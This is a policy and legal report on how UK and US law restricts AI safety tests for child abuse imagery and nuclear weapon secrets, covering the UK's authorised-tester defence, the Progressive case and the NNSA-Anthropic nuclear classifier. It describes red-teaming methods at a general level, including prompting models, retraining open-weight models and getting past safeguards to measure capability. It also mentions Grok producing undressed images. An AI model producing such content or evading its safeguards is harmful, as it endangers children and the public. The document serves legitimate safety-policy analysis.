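# Abuse-imagery testing law as a precedent for legally restricted AI capability tests

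## How the law can forbid a safety test

A capability test checks whether an AI model can do a specified dangerous or prohibited thing, such as writing working malware or coaching a novice through growing a pathogen. Developers, outside researchers and government institutes run these tests to learn what harm a model could do in the wrong hands. Most of the tests are lawful, but in a few cases the test itself, its output or the sharing of its results may be a crime. The clearest case is testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material ("abuse imagery" in this report, which includes images made wholly or partly by AI where the law covers them). In 2026 the United Kingdom created a legal defence for organisations that the government authorises to run that test, while the United States has nothing comparable.

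People want the test because the problem is growing. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the association of US state attorneys general, says the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, received roughly 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. These are reports rather than distinct images, and part of the rise may come from companies looking harder.

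Capability tests on models with safeguards usually involve red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave as a hostile user would. Experts do some of this by hand, and some is done with automated runs that send a model large volumes of prompts and score the responses. According to Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry body for child protection, manual testing is better at finding new lines of attack and automated testing is better at producing quantitative results. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, describes a simple example. A research team asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70% complied.

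### When success is the offence

If a tester prompts a model for abuse imagery of children and the safeguards hold, no image is created. If the safeguards fail, the tester has an image that shows the model is unsafe, but it may be a crime to make or keep that image, and it is also evidence against the tester. Even an attempt that produces no image may be illegal. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, treats direct prompting for abuse imagery as illegal in itself in the US.

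The problem gets worse when a tester needs to measure how often a model produces abuse imagery, because that takes many attempts and each success is another illegal image. The rate matters because, as the Technology Coalition points out, 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million.

A thorough test can also involve several offences at once. Mai and colleagues list five kinds of act that criminal law may address: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, making or providing a tool that produces it, and making or providing materials that teach others how. A tester who saves outputs for later scoring possesses them, and sending them to a second reviewer may count as distribution. Offenders also retrain open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on abuse imagery at home, and a realistic test would have to imitate that.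 Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly produce a tool designed for creating abuse imagery, and a model retrained for a test could closely resemble one. A careful write-up of which methods worked might resemble a manual for offenders, which is illegal to possess in England and Wales.

Testers who avoid the subject can still produce illegal images by accident. Their company must then report the images to NCMEC or the relevant authority. The Technology Coalition has written a standard template on which the company can explain that the image came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. The template helps the people who sort the reports, but it does not give anyone permission to test for such images on purpose.

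### What a law may forbid, and how it can make room

Laws in several fields, including abuse imagery, obstruct safety tests. These laws forbid different things, so the legal problem arises at different points in a test.

- A law may forbid making or holding the output. Abuse imagery is the example, and the trouble starts when the model complies.
- A law may forbid holding the physical material. Someone who wants to know whether a model's advice on growing anthrax bacteria would work at the bench needs the bacteria, which in the US are a select agent: a pathogen or toxin on a federal list whose possession, use and transfer require registration. Questioning the model needs no registration, but the laboratory work does.
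- A law may forbid passing on information. Restricted Data is the category of US nuclear-weapon and nuclear-material information that is secret by statute. If a model produced some of it, a tester could break the law by emailing the transcript to a colleague without clearance.
- A law may forbid gaining access to the system. US copyright law bans circumvention, which means bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a researcher may have to get past such a lock before any test can begin. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes a ruling that clarified the position of some common AI testing techniques without granting a formal exemption for research on AI trustworthiness.

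Governments have several ways to allow a test that the law otherwise forbids. A statutory defence is a rule in legislation that makes a person not guilty of a prohibited act if they met stated conditions. The act stays a crime for everyone else, and a tester who is prosecuted relies on the defence. A licence is official permission that makes the act lawful from the start. The two can overlap. The UK scheme for abuse imagery is a defence, but only organisations with prior authorisation can use it.

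A safe harbour protects anyone who follows stated rules of conduct from liability, without requiring them to apply first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) uses the term for the legal protection of hackers who do research in good faith. The lack of an application process appeals to independent researchers, but it is also a weakness, because someone with bad motives can claim to have followed the rules.

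Prosecutors can also decline to bring cases. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Such a policy is quick to write and needs no legislation, but it leaves the law unchanged and the next administration can withdraw it.

Finally, the state can run the test itself. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a law firm's note, describes a draft bill under which the US Energy Secretary would set up a programme of red-team tests for advanced AI. The law already allows something similar for abuse imagery. In Kale and colleagues' table of who may do what with the material, only law enforcement may generate it. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC may store abuse imagery and train detection software on it, but they may not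 test what a generative model can produce. The police are allowed to run such tests, but the same paper notes that they might lack the money or technical skill.

### United States law on testing for abuse imagery

Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains that two federal statutes matter most. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code prohibits knowingly possessing, receiving or disseminating "child pornography", which since 2003 has included a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. Section 1466A prohibits producing as well as possessing obscene depictions of minors, even if the child depicted does not exist.

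The reach of both depends on the First Amendment. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that merely appear to show a minor, reasoning that making them harms no child. On Pfefferkorn's reading, the government may still punish an AI-made image if it depicts an identifiable child, if the model's training data included real abuse imagery, or if the image is obscene. Under the three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Any other AI-made image that appears to show a minor is probably protected speech.

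So some successful tests would produce lawful images. But the tester cannot know beforehand what the model will draw, and would be asking a jury to agree about community standards afterwards. The condition about training data poses a bigger problem for the tester. Kale and colleagues report that researchers have found abuse imagery in datasets used to train popular models, and Mai and colleagues describe determining whether a given model has trained on such images as an unsolved technical problem. Whether a test image is criminal may therefore depend on a fact about the model that the tester cannot reliably establish.

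Neither statute has an exception for testing models. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said so in a January 2026 television interview about Grok, the xAI chatbot that had been altering photographs to undress people at users' request (Landers, Cuevas and Craig, *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*). Mai and colleagues still found no US exemption in November 2026.

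Accounts differ on whether any states exempt testing. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that some states, including Arkansas, have written an exemption for adversarial testing into their laws on possessing abuse imagery, whereas the overview by Mai and colleagues shows no state-level exemption. The disagreement matters little to a company deciding whether to test, because federal law applies even in states with an exemption, and a state legislature cannot grant immunity from it.

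Congress has considered many bills on AI and abuse imagery, most of which punish offenders or deal with the aftermath. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to act on valid removal requests within 48 hours. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ENFORCE Act, which would subject people who make abuse imagery with AI to the same penalties as other offenders, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025). MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two senators were adding measures to the annual defence bill, including the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host the material.

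Two other bills are more relevant. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, presented in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), would encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse imagery, and Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* describes limited liability protection for those who take part. But a model can combine innocent images of children with adult pornography, so one trained on clean data may still produce abuse imagery. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which went from the Senate to the House in May 2026, would shield "approved vendors" that store abuse imagery under contract for police and prosecutors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It does not address testing, but it suggests that senators will write an immunity for private companies that handle this material, provided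 the class is narrow and the work is for the police.

### How the law limits company testers

Pfefferkorn has made the fullest case that the present law does harm. She told Mithani that people who red-team for a company work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that offenders do not hold back in the same way. A company that sincerely wants a safer model may face legal risk for trying to build one. According to Kale and colleagues, developers currently either test lawful substitutes for the forbidden content or avoid such testing altogether.

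Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) expects enforcement of laws on AI-made abuse imagery to fall on the user who creates or shares an image, not on the supplier of the tool, and concludes that these laws do not hamper the business of OpenAI, Meta or Google. That may be right about selling a model, but an employee who prompts the company's own model during a test is its user. Elsewhere, suppliers may be liable too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study by German legal scholars, computer scientists and cybercrime prosecutors, concludes that a developer or researcher who publishes a model may be liable for assisting a user's offence, depending partly on how well the model's content moderation works. Such a developer has a legal reason to test the model's safeguards, even though the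 test itself could lead to prosecution.

It is hard to say how much testing the US law prevents. Mithani's article mentions no prosecution of a good-faith tester, and companies rarely discuss the subject in public. Anthropic told her that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how they stay within the law. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, gave the most direct testimony. He said that his team would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because nobody can tell which parts are legally risky. When Thorn's models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorized to store abuse imagery.

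In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, a newspaper essay prompted by the xAI affair, Pfefferkorn (2026) called on Congress to pass a safe harbour. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, agreed with her about the law but doubted that xAI had much interest in making its model safer. The objection seems fair, because legal protection removes a reason not to test but will not make an unwilling company test. Pfefferkorn also told Mithani that she meets resistance in Congress from people who see any protection for red teaming as a favour to large technology companies.

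Any government that wants these tests done has to decide exactly what it forbids, who may lift the ban, on what conditions, and who sees the results. The last question gets the least attention. As Mai and colleagues note, a computer security researcher who finds a flaw can notify a coordinating body and delay publication until there is a fix. No such body exists for the misuse of generative AI, and some of the people a tester would have to notify, such as the operators of nudification services, profit from the flaw.

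## Authorising named testers, as UK law on abuse imagery now allows

The UK's statutory defence for authorised testers rests on sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

Nobody seems able to use the defence yet. Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that create the defence, and ministers then authorise testers under those regulations. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of any regulations or authorised testers. Until both exist, a UK company that prompts its own model for abuse imagery faces the same legal risk as before the Act.

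### The government's case for authorisation

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, proposed the two sections on 12 November 2025, while the Act was still a bill. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains to Parliament why ministers want to make law by regulation, argued that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce abuse imagery, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed, or check whether a repair had worked. The need to check repairs helps explain why the Home Office wanted testing to be continuous, since a developer that fixes a weakness has to run the same attack again to see whether the fix holds, and again when the next version of the model is ready.

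Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint presented the proposal in the House of Lords on 27 November 2025. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, he told peers that developers and public safety organisations could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test. He said a legal defence would let a company learn what its models were capable of and design out the harmful outputs.

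The government announced the plan under a headline about reports of AI-made abuse imagery more than doubling. The figures, in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The IWF acted on 426 reports between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. But each report is a webpage, which may hold one image or many, and the number of individual AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though the share in the gravest legal category rose from 41% to 56%. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet, gives 3,443 AI-made abuse videos for the whole of 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies that the IWF had found only 13 the year before.

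Letting ministers pick the testers needs a separate justification, because Parliament could have written an exemption for all good-faith testing into the Act. The UK government preferred to have Parliament settle the principle and ministers choose the testers and set the conditions. Its reasons were mostly practical. The right testers will change over time, and slow approval of new ones could leave a gap in testing. The conditions will be technical and will need revising as models change. The government also argued that the offences are grave enough for ministers to need some control over whom they exempt.

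The seriousness of the offence is probably the strongest argument for authorising named testers. Under a safe harbour, an offender caught with abuse imagery could claim to have been testing. Under the UK scheme, that claim fails without an authorisation, which the police can check much more easily than a motive. Clear written conditions would also help honest testers by removing the kind of legal doubt that holds back Thorn's engineers in the US.

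### What section 111 lets ministers do

The power to authorise testers belongs to "the Secretary of State", which in UK law means any of the senior ministers with that title. The UK government expects the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary to choose the testers, and has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Ministers could also authorise civil servants. An AI developer could get permission to test its own product, which raises the question of whether the testing would be independent.

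An authorisation would cover "technology testing activities", which section 111 defines by two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material. An analyst might examine a model that offenders share with each other. The UK government reported that the IWF found a webpage with links to such models, which featured the likeness of 128 named victims. The second purpose is to test whether a person could use the technology to create prohibited material, whatever its maker intended. This would cover a developer checking an ordinary image generator before release. Both purposes extend to technology that only facilitates the creation of the material, so a tester could also examine a chatbot that writes prompts for another company's image model.

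The definition covers both a test and activities "in connection with" it. Storing the outputs for later scoring, or passing them to a second reviewer, would probably qualify. A narrower version of the power in the original bill expressly mentioned retaining information, whereas section 111 relies on the general phrase. The phrase less clearly covers training a filter on the outputs, which is arguably a repair and not a test. Lord Hanson's hope that companies would design out harmful outputs may depend on whether such training is covered, so the regulations should specify this.

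Section 111 lists several things that the regulations may do:

- They can attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave ministers to decide the conditions.
- They can provide for ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
- They can provide for enforcement when a tester breaks a condition, including new criminal offences with a fine as the maximum penalty.
- They can charge testers fees to recover what the scheme costs the government, including the cost of checking that testers comply.

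Conditions are optional under section 111, which contains no criteria for choosing testers and no public register of them. Lord Hanson promised the Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", and the UK government said experts in AI and child safety would help design them, with attention to data security, leaks and the wellbeing of the researchers who see the material. These are ministers' promises, and a later government could keep the power while relaxing the conditions.

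The regulations will also have to settle what happens to an authorised tester who breaks a condition, say by keeping images on an unsecured laptop. The tester might only be fined, or might lose the defence and face prosecution for possessing the images. The UK government wanted the option of a fine for "authorised, but non-compliant, testers", which suggests that at least some breaches would lead only to a fine. Companies will want to know this before they apply, because their employees would be at risk of prison.

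An authorisation would provide a defence only to UK offences, so a company that sent test images from London to reviewers in California would still have to comply with US federal law.

### Which offences the defence could cover

Section 112 lists the "relevant offences" to which ministers can create a defence. The list also determines what testers may look for, because section 111 defines "prohibited material" as anything in relation to which a relevant offence may be committed. Section 112 has twelve entries for England and Wales and separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

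The list includes at least one offence for each of the five kinds of act that a thorough test can involve, from creating the content to holding instructions for others, so a tester would not have to stop partway for lack of a defence. It also covers several offences involving adults, including possessing extreme pornography and creating a fake intimate image of someone without consent.

Some of the listed offences apply to text. One is possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on abusing children sexually. Others cover obscene articles and indecent messages. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), sent on the day of the announcement, cites advice on grooming techniques as an example of what the wider power would let testers look for. A tester could ask a chatbot how to win a child's trust in order to abuse them,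 and keep any answer as evidence that the safeguards had failed.

Section 112 also has some gaps. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that since 6 November 2026 it has been an offence to possess or publish pornography that depicts strangulation, or that depicts sexual activity with someone under 16, even if an adult plays that person. Both offences cover AI images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. Section 112, in its August 2026 text, lists the strangulation offence but not the one about under-16s. A tester who probes how close a model will come to abuse imagery could easily produce an image of an adult playing a child. A defence of "legitimate reason" might protect a tester who keeps such an image, but the same defence applies to strangulation images, so it does not explain why Parliament listed only one of the two offences.

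The August text also has no entry for the separate offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for the police on this offence. A tester who only used such a tool might not commit this offence, but one who built a copy for a realistic test could.

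### Parliament approves the rules and ministers choose the testers

Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve draft regulations before ministers can create the defence or change the list of offences. Ministers must also consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters those authorities could legislate on themselves. Lord Hanson told peers that both wanted the defence to apply in their jurisdictions.

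Once the regulations are in place, ministers can authorise a tester without going back to Parliament, and can set that tester's conditions if the regulations leave this to them. The UK government defended this by calling the choice of testers "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That reasonably describes most licensing, and a parliamentary vote on each tester would be slow and turn a technical judgement into a political one. But Parliament may have to approve the regulations without knowing which companies will benefit. Members who care who is authorised should check the regulations for selection criteria and a duty to publish the names, because this vote may be their only chance to insist on either.

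### The new offence of making an image generator

The same Act creates an offence aimed at the models that offenders retrain to produce abuse imagery. A person commits it by making or adapting a "thing" for creating such images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. A UK company can commit the offence abroad, and a director who consents to it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

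The UK government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. The wording supports this for general image models, which are not "made or adapted" to produce abuse imagery merely because they can. But a red team that retrains a model to produce such imagery, to see how easily an offender could do it, has adapted the model for that purpose. Those testers most need a defence, and the offence has several that do not depend on section 111.

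| Who has the defence | What the person must prove | Does a minister have to authorise it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The act was for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings | No |
| Members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the intelligence agencies | The act was for one of the agency's functions | No |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator, with its staff, contractors and anyone assisting it | The act was for Ofcom's online safety functions | No |
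| Testers authorised under section 111 | Whatever the regulations require | Yes |

The defence for preventing crime is not limited to the police, so a company that retrained a model for a safety test could argue that it wanted to stop offenders from doing the same. Relying on this defence would be risky, though, because the company would have to prove its purpose in court after being charged, and the defence applies only to the image-generator offence. Once the retrained model produced an image, the company would need a separate defence to the charge of making it. Section 111 is more useful here because one authorisation could cover the tool, the images and the sharing of results.

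Ofcom is better placed because its defence extends to people who assist it, so it could bring in outside specialists to handle these models without asking a minister to authorise them. The UK government says the defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies follow those in the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main law against making indecent images of children. Ofcom may therefore already be able to do some of this testing, as long as the test serves its online safety work.

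The image-generator offence was not yet in force when the government's official legislation website updated its text on 25 August 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK ministers set the start date for England and Wales, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set it for their own territories. Ministers have brought other parts of the Act into force since August, so the position may have changed. Until the offence starts, holding a model retrained to make abuse imagery is not in itself a crime, as Lord Hanson acknowledged in the Lords, though using the model to make an image already is.

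### Could ministers add offences that have nothing to do with imagery?

Section 112(5) lets ministers amend the list "so as to change the meaning of 'relevant offence'". Those words do not limit new entries to images, or even to sexual offences. Each new entry would also widen the meaning of prohibited material, and so what testers could look for. On the wording alone, ministers could add the offence of possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist. An authorised tester could then check whether a chatbot will write bomb-making instructions, and keep the instructions if it does.

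The UK government described a much more modest purpose. It told Parliament that it needed the power to keep up with "changes to the criminal law relating to prohibited images". It had in mind routine updates, for example if the Scottish Parliament created or repealed an offence, or if Westminster passed a new one and forgot to update the list. Such an oversight may explain the missing offence about under-16s. The heading of section 111 also refers to "Obscenity etc offences", and the section is in a part of the Act about sexual offences.

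Lord Hanson told peers on the same day that the defence would extend to grooming advice, so the reference to images cannot mark its exact limit. The government also accepted that changes to the list could expand the defence.

On the most plausible reading, ministers could safely add new offences about sexual or obscene material in any medium, but adding an offence from an unrelated field would invite a legal challenge. Lawyers call a power to rewrite an Act by regulation a "Henry VIII power", and UK courts tend to interpret such powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt. A minister could reply that the scope is clear here, since the wording is general and both Houses would have approved the change. No court has considered the point, so the law is unsettled. A new Act would be a safer legal basis for authorised testing in another field.

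The definitions would also fit some offences badly. Section 111 is about technology that creates prohibited material, so it suits crimes of making or possessing something much better than a crime like breaking into a computer, where the harm lies in what the model does.

### Testing is allowed but not compulsory

Section 111 helps companies that want to test but does not require any company to do so. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory so that child safety becomes part of product design, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

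Her objection is strong because the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to apply. They would have to accept conditions, and perhaps pay fees, for results they may not want to see. The image-generator offence could even discourage some companies from testing. A person who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that a model was built for abuse imagery has a defence to possessing or supplying it. A website that hosts models uploaded by its users must promptly remove any that it knows was built for this purpose. Testing could give the site that knowledge, so a site that never tests its models can more easily plead ignorance.

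If the law required every developer to test directly, many more people would handle abuse imagery, including at small companies with poor security. Parliament could avoid much of this by letting developers hire an authorised specialist. It would also make no sense to require testing while it is still a crime, and the regulations that would create a defence do not appear to exist yet.

Ministers have not committed to a duty to test for abuse imagery. The closest measure is section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services by regulation. The 2023 Act requires social media and search companies to deal with illegal content, but it left out many chatbots. Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in the Lords that a chatbot could generate content that would be illegal if a human produced it. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms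 To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that the government promised in February 2026 to close the gap, after a chatbot built into a social media platform had produced sexualised images and abuse imagery.

The new duties could cover how a company designs its AI service, and could include assessing the risk that the service will produce illegal content. This might bring about much of what the NSPCC wants. A company can't assess very convincingly whether its chatbot will produce abuse imagery without trying to make it do so, and to do that lawfully it would need an authorisation or someone who has one. But a regulator might accept a desk-based assessment or a test with harmless content, and then companies could comply without ever testing for abuse imagery directly.

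A more general duty to test models is possible. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would consider forcing companies to test models before release if that proved necessary. He was responding to a run of cybersecurity incidents, not to abuse imagery, and gave no timetable.

Parliament required ministers to publish draft regulations on the duties of AI services, or report on their progress, by 31 December 2026. It set no deadline for the regulations that would allow testing for abuse imagery.

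## Testing by the state itself, as with nuclear secrets

Ministers can leave the test for abuse imagery to a company because the company's reviewers can see whether the model has produced any. A developer that asks its model how to build the core of a nuclear bomb may get a fluent, detailed answer, but its staff probably cannot tell whether the design would work. The people who can tell hold security clearances, and most of them work for governments or weapons laboratories.

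A scientist's verdict on a model's answers may be secret too. Suppose a model offers ten weapon designs and a weapons scientist marks eight as wrong and two as right. The unmarked list is of little use to a terrorist, who would not know which designs to trust, so the scientist's ticks and crosses alone make it much more dangerous. A government that authorised a private company to run this test would have to share the secret knowledge needed for grading and make sure the company guarded the results. It is simpler for the government to do the testing itself, and the US has done so with at least one developer's models.

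### What counts as Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised the Act in 1954. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents, gives the legal definition. Restricted Data is all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

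Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is supposedly "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this doctrine treats the information as classified from the moment it is created, whether by a government laboratory or a student working alone. A model that worked out a weapon design from published physics could therefore produce Restricted Data even if nobody had leaked anything.

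The definition, read literally, would cover much of what an ordinary physics degree teaches. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) narrows it by having officials presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making the material are classified. Officials can classify new information only if they also expect its release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". They must first consider whether experts already know it, whether it would help terrorists and whether the public would benefit from it. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify it.

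The same regulations leave unclear when information generated by a private person becomes secret. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides. But if a private person generated it without a government contract, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. A tester's transcript might therefore be secret from the start, or only after that written decision. The decision would seem to have little purpose if secrecy were automatic, though the department could reply that it merely confirms the information's existing status.

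The criminal offences depend heavily on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life, even if they obtained the data lawfully. A person who passes it on with only "reason to believe" that it will be used in one of those ways faces a maximum of ten years, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*. The U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* punishes people for acquiring the data only if they intend to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

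An honest tester therefore faces less legal risk here than with abuse imagery, where knowingly possessing an illegal image can itself be a crime. The main risk comes from passing the answer on, because a prosecutor could argue that even a well-meaning tester had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson note that the Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act.

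### Why the Progressive case settled so little

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, he maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the danger lay in how he had combined the information, since nobody had published some of the concepts together before.

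In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the federal trial judge temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. He recognised that a mistake against the magazine would seriously damage its First Amendment rights, but wrote that a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*). The injunction was to last until a full trial and covered only the parts of the article that the Energy Secretary had designated as Restricted Data.

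The case never went to trial. Other people published much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own conclusions secret, and one trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

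The statute's meaning is also disputed. James Goodale, in a column for the New York Law Journal, pointed out that the Act punishes a person who "communicates" Restricted Data, and that national security laws typically distinguish communicating from publishing. The government had tried to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case, when it sued *The New York Times* over a leaked history of the Vietnam War, and lost. If the distinction holds here, a tester could commit the offence by sending a dangerous answer to one colleague but not by printing it in a journal.

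Zhang and Henderson think the Progressive case shows how a court might treat AI. A model that combines public facts into a workable design does roughly what the government accused Morland of doing, so its output may well count as communicating Restricted Data. For an open-weight model, they suggest, the weights might be Restricted Data if users can extract the information from them. They also observe that Warren seemed to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article. A court that followed him might draw the same inference about an AI developer, especially one that had warned publicly about nuclear risks from its models. Developers would then have a reason to keep quiet about the dangers that a test is meant to reveal.

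### How secrecy affects each step of a test

Writing a good test question may require secret knowledge. Asking a chatbot how fission works reveals little about the risk, because textbooks explain it. A useful question is about the few details that hold a weapon-maker back, so it can itself reveal which details matter. A cleared expert who writes such questions must submit them to someone trained to classify documents if they might contain Restricted Data. Outside testers have no such check, but they also lack secret knowledge, so their questions are more likely to be harmless and less likely to uncover a risk.

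The testers then have to get the model to answer. If it runs on the developer's ordinary servers, a dangerous answer will be on a system not approved for nuclear secrets, and may be stored in logs that many employees can read. Running the model inside a secure government facility would solve this, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Even then, a refusal does not show that the model cannot produce the information. To measure capability, the testers would need to get past the safeguards or obtain a version without them.

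Grading the model's answers causes the most trouble. The Department of Energy warns in its booklet that a US expert's analysis of a foreign nuclear programme can turn the information into Restricted Data, and that "a simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough". The regulations also forbid cleared people to confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in published sources. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's private answers, although the rule was not written for them. A grade from someone who knows the truth gives the reader information that the model did not have.

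A company also can't solve the problem by hiring a good physicist. The booklet tells officials at other agencies, including those who handle secrets every day, to refer suspicious documents to the Energy Department instead of judging for themselves. Its example is the word "barrier", which may be sensitive in a document about enriching uranium but not in one about fences. A physicist without access to the department's guides would find many errors in a model's answer, but would struggle to tell whether a plausible answer was correct or whether it was secret.

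Most companies would find it close to impossible to store potentially classified test results, though a government laboratory can do so easily. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* tells staff at the US weapons laboratory to work with potentially classified information only on approved classified computers. If they are unsure how secret something is, they mark it at the highest level the system can hold until a classifier has reviewed it. Moving a file to an ordinary computer requires an authorised transfer point. A developer without such a system could not lawfully handle a model's answer that might be classified the way Sandia would, and deleting the answer would destroy the evidence that the safeguards had failed.

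Finally, somebody has to tell the developer what went wrong. A bare "fail" protects the secret but gives engineers almost no information about what to fix. The full transcript would help them much more, but outside the Defense Department a person needs a "Q" clearance to see Restricted Data at the Secret level or above. Nuclear export rules may add restrictions if some engineers are foreign nationals. The government could clear a few employees at each developer, but they would still have to explain the problem to colleagues without revealing the details.

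### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has tried a compromise with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

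After about a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to work on a safeguard. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew on its red teaming to list indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic's engineers then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, without needing to see the secrets that informed the list.

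The NNSA and Anthropic still had to check that the classifier worked. The agency could not share classified examples, and the company did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the correct labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

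Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96% accurate. The more exact figure was 96.2%, combining a detection rate of 94.8% on harmful prompts with no false alarms on benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

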